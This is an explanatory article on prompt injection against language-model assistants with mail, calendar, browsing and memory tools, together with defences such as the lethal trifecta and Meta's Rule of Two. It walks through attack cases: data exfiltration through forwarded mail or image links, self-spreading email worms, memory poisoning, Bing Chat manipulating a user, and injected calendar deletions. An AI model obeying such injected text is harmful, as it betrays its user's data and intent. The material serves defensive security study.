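# Prompt injection in language-model applications and the security of assistants with email and calendar access

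## How applications feed text to a language model, and why it can obey text it should only read

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. An attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model depart from what the developer or the user asked. The attack requires no stolen password or programming error of the usual kind, only a way to get text to where the model will read it. A language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and so do the mail and calendar assistants that companies now build on the same models. Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, put it first in its original list for language-model applications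 in August 2023 and kept it there in the next edition (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*).

Suppose a user asks an assistant, a chatbot that can also act on the user's accounts, to summarise today's mail. One of the messages is from a stranger and contains a sentence meant for the assistant rather than the user, asking it to send the tax documents in the mailbox to an outside address. Anyone can attempt this by sending an email, without breaking into the user's account. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes nearly this case as a hypothetical danger for the company's browser agent.

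### The context and the tool loop

The model reads only its context, the whole sequence of text it receives before it produces its next output, and has no direct access to the mailbox. The application assembles this context every time it calls the model. The system prompt comes first and holds the developer's standing instructions, such as that this is a mail assistant, that summaries should be short, and that it should send nothing unless the user asks. Next come descriptions of the available tools, then the conversation so far, ending with the current request. Rijo describes a production system's prompt as being assembled from these same parts, after which the software appends the output of each tool as more text.

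At this point the context contains no mail, and the model cannot fetch any because it can only produce text. Developers therefore train and instruct the model to write tool calls, which are pieces of output in a fixed structure that name a function and its arguments, such as a search of the inbox for messages dated today. The surrounding software recognises the tool call, runs the search with the user's access rights and adds the result, twelve full messages, to the end of the context. It then calls the model again. The model now reads the system prompt, the request, its earlier tool call and all twelve messages, and produces either another tool call, for example to open an attachment, or an answer for the user.

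He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write this loop down compactly. Let $T_u$ be the user's task, $A_i$ the model's action at step $i$, and $O_i$ the observations, meaning whatever the tools returned at that step. The context at the start of step $t$ is

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

and the software draws the next action from the model's probability distribution over outputs given that context:

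$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t).$$

The loop continues as long as the output contains a tool call. The notation omits the system prompt, which stays the same from step to step and can be treated as part of $\pi$. In the mail case, $A_1$ is the search, $O_1$ is the twelve messages, and $A_2$ should be the summary. But $O_1$ has the same status in $H_2$ as the user's request, even though the stranger wrote one of the twelve messages.

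### What counts as an attack

Two more symbols are enough to state the attack. Let $T_m$ be the attacker's task, here the forwarding of the tax documents. The attacker cannot touch the system prompt, the user's request or the model itself, but does control some of what a tool returns, so that at some step the model receives an altered observation $O'_t$ in place of $O_t$. The context becomes $H'_{t+1}$, and the next action comes from the same distribution as before, $\pi(\cdot \mid H'_{t+1})$. Write $\tau$ for the whole sequence of actions that follows. The attack succeeds if

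$$\Phi_{T_m}(\tau) = 1,$$

where $\Phi_{T_m}$ is a test that comes out as 1 when the run carries out the attacker's task. In an experiment the test usually looks for the telltale tool call, such as a message to the outside address. Whether the user also gets a summary plays no part in the definition. An assistant could do both jobs, and the user might then notice nothing.

For an application without tools, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses an even simpler notation. The application joins a developer's prompt $p$ and some data $d$ end to end, written $p \,\|\, d$, and the model computes $\mathcal{F}(p \,\|\, d)$. Whoever writes $d$ can put their own task in it.

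The attacker's task sometimes needs tools that the user's task does not. In an example from He et al., the user requests a summary and the attacker gets the assistant to make a payment. The attack depends on a payment tool that the summary doesn't require, so an assistant without that tool could not carry it out. But if the user asks the assistant to summarise something and publish the result, an attacker can get it to publish other content using only the tools the user's task needs. Limiting the assistant to those tools does not prevent this attack, because the attack changes only the arguments passed to them.

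The definition is also hard to apply in some cases. If a user tells an assistant to complete the to-do list in a shared file, and an attacker can edit the file, then any item the attacker adds falls within what the user asked for. He and colleagues exclude such cases from their threat model. They include a similar case, in which the user asks the assistant to read a web page and write to Alice if the page is in English and to Bob if it is not. The page's language may properly determine which of the two gets the email, but an email to Carol is an attack. Requests in email are hard to classify because much ordinary business mail asks somebody to do something. A user who asks for a summary of the inbox has given the senders no say in what the assistant does, while one who asks it to deal with the inbox has given them some, and it is not obvious how much.

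The stranger's email is an indirect injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the application fetches, such as an email, an invitation, a file or a web page. The US standards institute NIST also calls this "agent hijacking". Kai Greshake and five co-authors established it as a threat in February 2023. In a direct injection, the person using the application types the instructions themselves. Rijo says they often do this to extract the system prompt or get past a content rule. The victim is usually the developer in a direct injection and the user in an indirect one.

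People often confuse both with jailbreaking. Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the term prompt injection, complained of this in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, make jailbreaking an attack on the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. The difference matters in the mail case because the forwarding is wrong only on account of who asked for it. Forwarding a document is otherwise an ordinary task for a mail assistant, which safety filters against dangerous content are not designed to block.

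In practice, writers use "prompt injection" more loosely than this. Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a user who gets a model past its guardrails with clever phrasing, which is closer to a jailbreak in Willison's terms. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model. That definition would exclude direct injection, yet OpenAI has since published results for what it calls direct prompt injection. An attack success rate, high or low, therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these attacks the testers ran.

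### One sequence of tokens

Applications already tell the model which part of the context is mail. Model providers define a small set of roles (system, user, assistant, tool), and the software puts special markers around each stretch of the context to show its role. Developers often also put delimiters around fetched text and add a sentence telling the model that it is only data. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a scheme in which the roles carry different amounts of authority. In this scheme, the system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as commands.

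The weakness of the scheme is that the markers, too, are tokens in the sequence. To see what this means one has to look at what happens to a token inside the model. The first step is a lookup that turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. There is one lookup table for the whole context, as Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, emphasise, so the word "forward" in the system prompt and the word "forward" in the stranger's email begin as the same vector. After that come many layers of a computation known as attention, in which each position in the sequence receives a weighted sum of vectors from other positions. Take a position $c$ from which the model will compute its next tool call. Pant and colleagues split the sum that arrives there into two parts, which without the layer indices look like this:

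$$\tilde{h}_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j \; + \; \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j$$

$T$ is the set of positions with trusted text, and $U$ is the set of all other positions. Pant and colleagues trust only the developer's instructions, so their $U$ includes the user's own words. The sum splits in the same way wherever one draws the line, and for the mail assistant it is more useful to put the user's request in $T$. $U$ then contains only untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the developer or the user could have written. The $h_j$ are the vectors at the positions in both sets, the $\alpha_{cj}$ are the attention weights, and $W_V$ is a matrix of learned numbers that is the same in both sums. Nothing in the network's design forces the second sum to be zero, and a model that gave the mail no weight could not summarise it. Ideally, the second sum would supply information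 and never authority, but the formula has no term for that distinction.

Any distinction a model makes between instructions and data is learned. Developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user's request and both above fetched text. This changes behaviour, but Rijo calls such ranking "a preference, not a partition." By contrast, a processor can refuse to execute a region of memory marked as data, whatever it contains. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data among its open research problems, with the qualification "if attainable", and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics.

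Ye and colleagues tried to measure how much the markers affect the way a model represents text. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one, unchanged, in the markers of five roles, including the model's private reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell which markers surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only from the markers' effect on the activations. They applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. With the correct markers in place, the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning. With all the markers removed, it scored 83%. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user markers, the same passages scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

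So the style of the text largely determined how the model represented its source, and the label hardly mattered. Ye and colleagues found the same across several models for text that reads like a user's request but carries the tool label, as the stranger's email does. A classifier can pick up patterns in a network that have no influence on its behaviour, but Ye and colleagues report that their scores do predict behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the markers work and the model only occasionally fails to follow them.

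### The name, and the comparison with SQL injection

Several people discovered the weakness independently in 2022. Preamble, an American AI security company, found that it could subvert classification tasks on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, and reported this privately to OpenAI by email on 3 May. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), which made the report public on 22 September. On 13 May, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to an equivalent of SQL injection, "like, a prompt-injection attack?" Willison (2025) credits this user with coining the term four months before Willison came up with it himself.

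The problem drew wider attention on 11 September 2022, when Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples of GPT-3 failing at translation. The prompt asked for a French version of an English text, but the text contained an instruction to write a certain phrase instead, and GPT-3 wrote the phrase. It did the same after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain instructions designed to trick the model, and that it must not follow them. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name and explained that the trick was a security problem because developers were already selling software that joined their own prompt to whatever a customer typed. Later that week, Twitter users got a recruitment company's bot to repeat its own instructions and threaten the president.

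SQL is the language in which most programs query databases, and the attack that bears its name is among the oldest on the web. A site that looks up a customer may build its query by joining a fixed string to the name the visitor typed. If the visitor types punctuation that ends the name early and then adds a command, the database runs the command. The cure is the parameterised query. The developer writes

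`select * from users where username = ?`

and passes the name separately, so that the database treats it as a name no matter what characters it contains. Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for instruction and input, and that injections in the input field worked on it anyway. Presumably the separation did not survive past the interface. In April 2023 Willison added a note that parameterised prompts looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

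The UK's National Cyber Security Centre went further in December 2025 and called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that in SQL injection, as in older attacks that smuggle code into a computer's memory, the machine really does process instructions and data differently. The bug is a mix-up between the two, and the right fix restores the difference. A language model has no such difference to restore, because it only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. Detectors, special training and markers around the data all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He has also seen security staff with years of web experience take prompt injection for a familiar kind of bug, and he worries that they therefore assume a familiar kind of fix exists.

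David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves. The mail assistant fits this description because it has the user's access to the mailbox, while the stranger can only send mail. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model remains confusable. Its owners should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and consider not using a model where they couldn't accept the remaining risk. He compares this with SQL injection, which was described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare through safer defaults only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave from applications whose designers haven't thought about prompt injection.

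The comparison with SQL injection is still right about the cause, since the problem begins when an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. David C disputes the expectation of a cure. His "next token" argument may prove a little too much, however. A language model has no built-in distinction between French and English either, yet it has learned to tell them apart very reliably. The lack of a built-in boundary shows that any boundary must be learned, but not how good a learned one can get or how well it will hold up against an attacker. David C himself writes only that prompt injection may well never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

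### Whether the weakness is permanent

Four days after proposing the name "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". He wanted to be sure he could secure language-model applications before he shipped any. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI in June 2026. Schneier and Raghavan argue that resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science", but they attribute some of the models' other failings to choices in training and engineering.

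Pant and colleagues have tried to turn this view into a theorem. They begin with a property that a secure system ought to have. Take any two pieces of untrusted content that mean the same thing for the task at hand. The model's control decisions, such as whether to authorise a tool call, should then be the same for both. They argue that no mechanism working solely inside the shared computation can guarantee this perfectly. One step concerns how well anything could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal vectors. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

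$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}\bigr),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors lie: 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Any overlap leaves some error. A further step is that a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behaviour over the infinitely many ways of encoding the same content.

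This establishes less than the word "impossible" suggests. With a TV of 0.998, the formula gives an error of one in a thousand, and nothing in the theorem prevents training from pushing the error lower. The argument also relies on an assumption about overlap. The raw token vectors plainly overlap, since developers and strangers use the same words, but Pant and colleagues assume that the vectors deeper in the network, which already carry traces of position and role markers, overlap too. They have some grounds for this, because known attacks work on real models, but whether training could one day separate the developers' vectors from the strangers' is a large part of the dispute. Even if finite training means that nobody can certify a model, the model won't necessarily fail.

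Pant and colleagues also say that the theorem does not apply to every system. It excludes designs with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, designs that structurally block attention from untrusted positions to the trusted computation that controls actions, and designs in which a mechanism outside the model decides on tool calls. The weakness is therefore permanent only as long as developers keep the present architecture and let the model's output decide which actions the system takes. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that everyone knows prevention is impossible in the general case. A reader similarly objected in July 2026 that the paper behind that remark was about jailbreaks and that other architectures seemed possible.

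OpenAI is the clearest representative of the other view, though it too promises no cure. In its post on Atlas, it wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It claims that the risk can be steadily reduced and attacks made harder, until people can trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Banks similarly stay in business even though nobody expects to abolish fraud. By July 2026, the company had a method it expected to scale. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trains against defending models, so that each side forces the other to improve. OpenAI then uses the attacks to train its next release. It reports that every release has been more robust than the one before and expects more computing power to continue the trend.

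Neither camp expects perfection, but they disagree about what sort of assurance a mail assistant needs. A parameterised query gives a guarantee against every input, including those nobody has thought of yet, while training gives a success rate against the attacks that somebody tried. Willison (2026) has moved some way towards the optimists. After about 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract a secret from a volunteer's assistant, he granted that the laboratories' training appears to make these attacks much harder. He would still not deploy a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

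The comparison with a trusted colleague is weak in one respect, because an attacker can often practise on a copy of the model the victim uses, while a swindler gets few chances to practise on a particular employee. OpenAI's automated attacker did something similar when it worked against a simulated vending-machine agent before successfully attacking the live one.

Ye and colleagues raise what is probably the central empirical question, which is why a model ignores the stranger's request when it does. The model may recognise the text as tool output, in which case it should ignore other wordings too. Or the request may resemble attacks from its training, in which case a new wording may get through. Ye and colleagues believe that present defences rely mostly on resemblance. OpenAI is betting that an attacker that keeps inventing new attacks will find enough of the possible attacks that the difference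 stops mattering.

How well a model must resist injected instructions depends on how often an attacker can try. The chart that prompted Schneier's post showed attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeding 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, and an attacker can send a fifteenth email as easily as the first.

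## What changes when a chatbot can use tools

The harm from an injection depends on what the application allows the model to do. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools. That is very little for a chatbot without tools and a great deal for an assistant with a mailbox. Each of the four common kinds of deployment below has its own risks as well as those of the kinds above it.

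| Deployment | Who can inject text | What an attacker can steal | What an attacker can alter | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only chatbot | The user, or the author of text the user pastes in | The system prompt; the conversation, if the user follows a link | Replies in that session | Mainly the developer; the user, in the case of pasted text |
| Chatbot that reads web pages or files | Anyone who can publish a page or edit a file it reads | The conversation and the contents of the files | Summaries, search results, the choice of sources | The user and people who rely on the answer |
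| Assistant that reads and writes mail and calendar | Anyone who can send the user an email or invitation | Mail, attachments, contacts, appointments, password-reset messages | Sent and deleted mail, events, replies in the user's name | The user, their correspondents and their employer |
| Always-on agent with memory | Any of these people, possibly weeks earlier | Facts from past sessions, files on the device | The agent's memory, files and settings | The same people, in later and unrelated tasks |

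### The text-only chatbot and its exceptions

A user who tricks a text-only chatbot, for example into insulting them, mostly affects their own session. The chatbot can only show text to that user, and the application builds a new context for the next user, without anything the first one typed.

The system prompt is an exception because it belongs to the developer, who may have put business rules or, carelessly, a password in it. The recruitment bot on Twitter leaked its system prompt. It also replied in public, so its threat against the president appeared under the company's name.

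A company may also be held responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer in private. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. It suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline did not permit. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims body, found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and awarded him $650.88, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. Nobody had injected anything, and it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI, according to *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan. A customer who tricked the chatbot into making the promise presumably could not claim to have relied on it, but a customer misled by text that somebody else injected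 would be in much the same position as Moffatt.

The user can also be the victim of an injection in a text-only chat. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) mentions an exploit in which a website adds instructions to text that visitors copy from it. A visitor who pastes that text into ChatGPT also pastes in the attacker's instructions.

### The assistant as a confused deputy

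Once a chatbot reads other people's mail, an attacker no longer has to be the user or get the user to paste anything. The assistant is then a confused deputy, and that problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, the essay that named the problem, Hardy tells a slightly altered true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

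According to Hardy, the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to supply a capability for the output file, and no ordinary user would have had one for the billing records.

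*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the same problem in AI agents: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Hardy's remedy is hard to apply to the mail assistant. His compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could give each the right authority. An assistant's model, however, computes every tool call from the whole context, and nothing in the call shows whether the user's request or the stranger's message caused it.

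Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, list three differences from the classic problem. The model's decisions are probabilistic, the authority passes through several parties, and the attacker's request arrives inside a document or email rather than as an explicit call to a program. In their example, a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was only to read. The payment service, which can check who is calling but not whose text prompted the call, receives a valid credential and pays.

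The text of an email may not be enough to tell whether it is a prompt injection. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) used 8,400 business emails in two versions that differ in one clause. One version claims an authority that the user may never have granted. Two detectors that saw only the email could hardly tell the versions apart. Judging such a message requires knowing what the user delegated.

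Some confused deputies in AI products are ordinary bugs. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security showed that any browser extension could get Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, to read the user's Gmail and calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the assistant started certain built-in tasks on a click without checking that the user had made it, so another extension could fake the click. Checking the click would fix this bug, but no comparable check exists for the stranger's email.

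*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where a user borrows permissions that the agent has and the user lacks, such as when an employee asks a company agent for everyone's salaries. The agent should then act with the employee's permissions instead of its own. This fix doesn't help the mail assistant, which already has only the user's permissions.

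### The first study of indirect injection

Greshake and colleagues began their work before companies had released many assistants of this kind, so they built a mock one, a chat application on OpenAI's models. It could search the web, view the page the user had open, fetch a URL, read and send email, read an address book and keep notes in a simple memory. All the tools returned prepared content, and none could reach a real system. To make the results reproducible, they set the models' sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from the choice of tokens.

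In the mail test, an incoming message got the model to read the address book and forward the message to the contacts in it. If the contacts' assistants did the same, the message would spread like a computer worm, though it was written in ordinary language. In the memory test, injected text got the model to save part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers reset the session, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. That brought the injection back into the context, and the assistant talked like a pirate again. The effect was harmless, but the attacker did not need to send a second message to cause it.

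The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, a real product that ran on GPT-4. To avoid planting anything on the public web, they put the injected text into local pages and opened these in the Edge browser, where Bing Chat could read the current page from a sidebar. The text told the chatbot to persuade the user without arousing suspicion, but did not suggest how. In one session, with a researcher playing a journalist, the chatbot asked whether the journalist wrote under a real name, and later offered a link with a code based on the name it had learned. Bing Chat followed jailbreak text when it came from a page, even though it ended the session when a user typed such text.

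Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six classes. Information gathering means stealing data, and fraud includes phishing links in the chatbot's answers. Intrusion covers remote control of the assistant and attacks that persist in its memory, while malware covers harmful links and the worm. Manipulated content means false or slanted answers, and attacks on availability make the assistant slow or useless. In one test of manipulated content, the researchers got Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In another, they told it to avoid The New York Times, and it searched on its own for evidence against the newspaper.

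In August 2023, Willison, in *Compromising LLMs*, called this the most thorough review of prompt injection he had seen. Its evidence, however, consists of demonstrations. The researchers did not measure success rates, which they considered too complex to do in a conversation that changes with every reply, and reported only that their attacks often worked at the first attempt. They tested the worm and the memory attack only on their own mock-up, which lacked the extra defences a commercial product may have. They had no access to the nearest real equivalents, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT's plugins. In a test on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, the injections became much less effective inside larger applications. The study showed that these attacks were possible and what harms to expect from them, but not how often they would succeed, especially against models trained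 since.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal private data: the assistant has access to the data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate outward. A user can check these conditions without knowing how the model works. The mail assistant meets all three, since the tax documents are in the mailbox, the stranger can send mail to it, and the assistant can send mail out.

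The outward channel is easy to overlook because it need not be a message. Any web request can carry stolen data in its address, including a request made by loading an image or clicking a link. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, leaked data through an image. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases of such theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browser agent Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel, which supports his view that the combination of capabilities matters. He worries most about users who combine tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, because no single vendor controls the combination or can close all its outward channels.

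*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) writes a similar condition as a formula. It concerns models with malicious behaviour hidden in their training, but the logic carries over. Data leaks only if

$$S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". For the mail assistant, $S$ is access to the tax documents, $T$ is the stranger's message taking effect on the model, $A$ is the authority to forward mail, $E$ is a permitted route to an outside address, and $R$ is an attacker able to read what arrives there. If any one of them is missing, the documents do not reach the attacker.

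Four months after Willison's post, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extended the idea from theft to other harmful actions. An agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means to write, overwrite or delete something, so [C] covers deleting a calendar event as well as sending an email. An agent that needs all three should not act on its own, and Meta requires human approval or some other reliable check. The rule is meant to apply until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. An agent may switch between permitted pairs during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens any private data.

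### Removing one capability from the mail assistant

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot that closely resembles the mail assistant. One option is to remove the untrusted content by letting the bot process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the stranger's message never enters the context. The summary then leaves out all mail from people the user doesn't know, which for many inboxes is much of the mail the user wants summarized. An attack can also still come through a friend. The worm that Greshake and colleagues built forwarded itself to the victim's contacts, so its copies would arrive from the people such a filter trusts. A friend may also unknowingly forward an attack written by a stranger.

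A mail assistant without access to private data might see only new messages from strangers but still be able to send mail and edit the calendar. A stranger could no longer use it to steal the tax documents, but could still get it to delete tomorrow's meeting or send a fraudulent message in the user's name. The trifecta does not cover these harms because they don't involve stealing data.

The third option lets the assistant keep reading the mailbox and strangers' emails but restricts what it can send. In Meta's version, Email-Bot can write only to trusted recipients, or a person must first check the draft. The stranger's request for the tax documents then fails when the assistant tries to send them, provided the application has also closed less obvious channels, such as images and links. The assistant can still delete the meeting if the developer follows Willison's test and blocks only outward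 communication. Following Meta's rule and removing all of [C] prevents the deletion too, so the stranger can corrupt only the summary.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the Rule of Two as the best practical advice available, but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". He argued that untrusted input together with the power to change state can do harm without any private data, as the deleted meeting shows. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter to the user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

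Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule stricter than it first appears. The user's calendar and outgoing mail are presumably sensitive systems, so an assistant that can write to them has [B] even if it can't read old messages. Any useful mail and calendar assistant therefore has [B], and if it reads messages from strangers, it also has [A]. In effect, the rule forbids such an assistant to send, delete or change anything on its own.

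### Harms that need no outward channel

The formula for leaks also shows why the two rules cover different harms. To delete an event, the stranger needs only an injection that takes effect ($T$) and an assistant with the authority to delete ($A$). No data has to leave, so closing the outward channel does not prevent the deletion. Researchers have used a malicious calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini delete events. The Rule of Two addresses this by removing $A$ or requiring a person to approve the deletion.

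An attacker needs only $T$ to cause a false summary. The assistant's job is to read the stranger's message and write an answer, so the developer cannot remove any more permissions. Greshake and colleagues had already obtained false summaries from Bing Chat, and they warned that an attacker could similarly get a personal assistant to hide emails. Meta acknowledges the gap and lists misinformation in the agent's reply among the "lower consequence outcomes" that the rule does not cover.

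That label seems doubtful for a mail assistant. If the summary leaves out a warning from the user's bank, or reports that a supplier has new account details, the user may pay the attacker even though the assistant called only the search tool. The journalist in the Bing Chat session was in a similar position, since the attack depended on the user clicking a link. An attacker can use a person who acts on the assistant's answers in place of the outward channel that the developer removed.

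David C relays a stricter principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading the stranger's email, the assistant could do only what the stranger can do, which rules out forwarding documents and deleting meetings. But a stranger is allowed to write to the user, so even this principle permits a false summary, and the user would be much less suspicious of the assistant's summary than of a stranger's email.

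### Memory and the limits of a session

Both rules become harder to apply when the agent keeps a memory. Meta defines a session by its fresh context window, so an agent could satisfy the rule in each of two sessions while carrying text from one to the other. It might read a stranger's web page on Monday without access to private data, and save a note. On Friday it might work with private data and be able to send mail, but read no new content from outside. If it also reads Monday's note, it brings the stranger's text into Friday's context. The rule holds only if the developer treats the memory as untrusted input, or treats writing to it as a change of state.

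*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, examines OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on the user's device. OpenClaw has all three parts of the trifecta, and its model runs in the same security domain as its tools, which have full system privileges. Injected text can make the agent alter its own memory files, so the attack survives a restart. Memory also gives an attacker more to steal, because facts from many earlier conversations are available in the compromised one.

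The delay makes such an attack difficult to trace. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document retrieved in a routine search can corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual visible at either point. The security company Forcepoint described the same danger in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. One attack in Chu's survey, MINJA, used only queries and succeeded in planting entries in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. A planted entry does harm only if a later task retrieves it and the model acts on it. The survey covers 116 papers, including 13 on benchmarks and evaluation, and Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

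## How LangChain and similar frameworks turned injected text into code, queries and web requests

Many developers use a framework instead of writing the tool loop themselves. A framework is a software library that connects a model to prompts, data sources and tools, and LangChain is the best known. According to The Hacker News (2026), in one week of March 2026 users downloaded LangChain's main package more than 52 million times, its core package more than 23 million times, and LangGraph, a companion library for agents that save their progress, more than 9 million times. A mistake in such a library affects applications whose developers may never have read the faulty code.

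### From a question to a query

One of LangChain's ready-made chatbots answers questions about a database. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) traced how it works on a mock job board, where a visitor might ask for the five best-paid jobs in London.

LangChain starts from a prompt template, a text with blanks. The template describes the model as an expert in PostgreSQL, a common database system, and has fields for the question, query, result and answer. LangChain fills in the visitor's question and a description of the tables, then calls the model, which continues the text by writing an SQL query. The model would otherwise go on to generate a made-up result, so LangChain stops it when it starts that field. LangChain then extracts the query from the model's output (a step called output parsing), runs it on the database, adds the returned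 rows to the prompt, and calls the model again to produce the answer.

A fixed sequence like this is called a chain. In an agent, the model chooses each next step, so one question can lead to several queries. Other parts of the framework load documents and web pages for the model to read, which is called retrieval. Others give the model tools for searching and calculating, or save the conversation so the application can resume it later.

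The risk arises between the two calls to the model. The visitor's words have shaped the query, but the database runs it with the chatbot's credentials. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, give a general definition for the case of program code. Let $I$ be the user's input, $\mathcal{M}$ the model and $\mathcal{E}$ a function that executes code. A framework function is vulnerable if it accepts $I$, involves the model, and ends by running

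$$\mathcal{E}(C), \quad \text{where } C \text{ comes from } \mathcal{M}(I) \text{ or from } I \text{ itself.}$$

On the job board, $\mathcal{E}$ is the database and $C$ is the query. The definition mentions only the user's input, but an advertisement a stranger posted on the site can also influence $C$ once the chatbot reads it. The attacker doesn't need to know SQL. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out that an instruction in plain language is enough, because the model translates it into a query.

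The damage from an injection depends mostly on what executes the model's output. In early versions of LangChain, this was often a Python interpreter with the server's full permissions.

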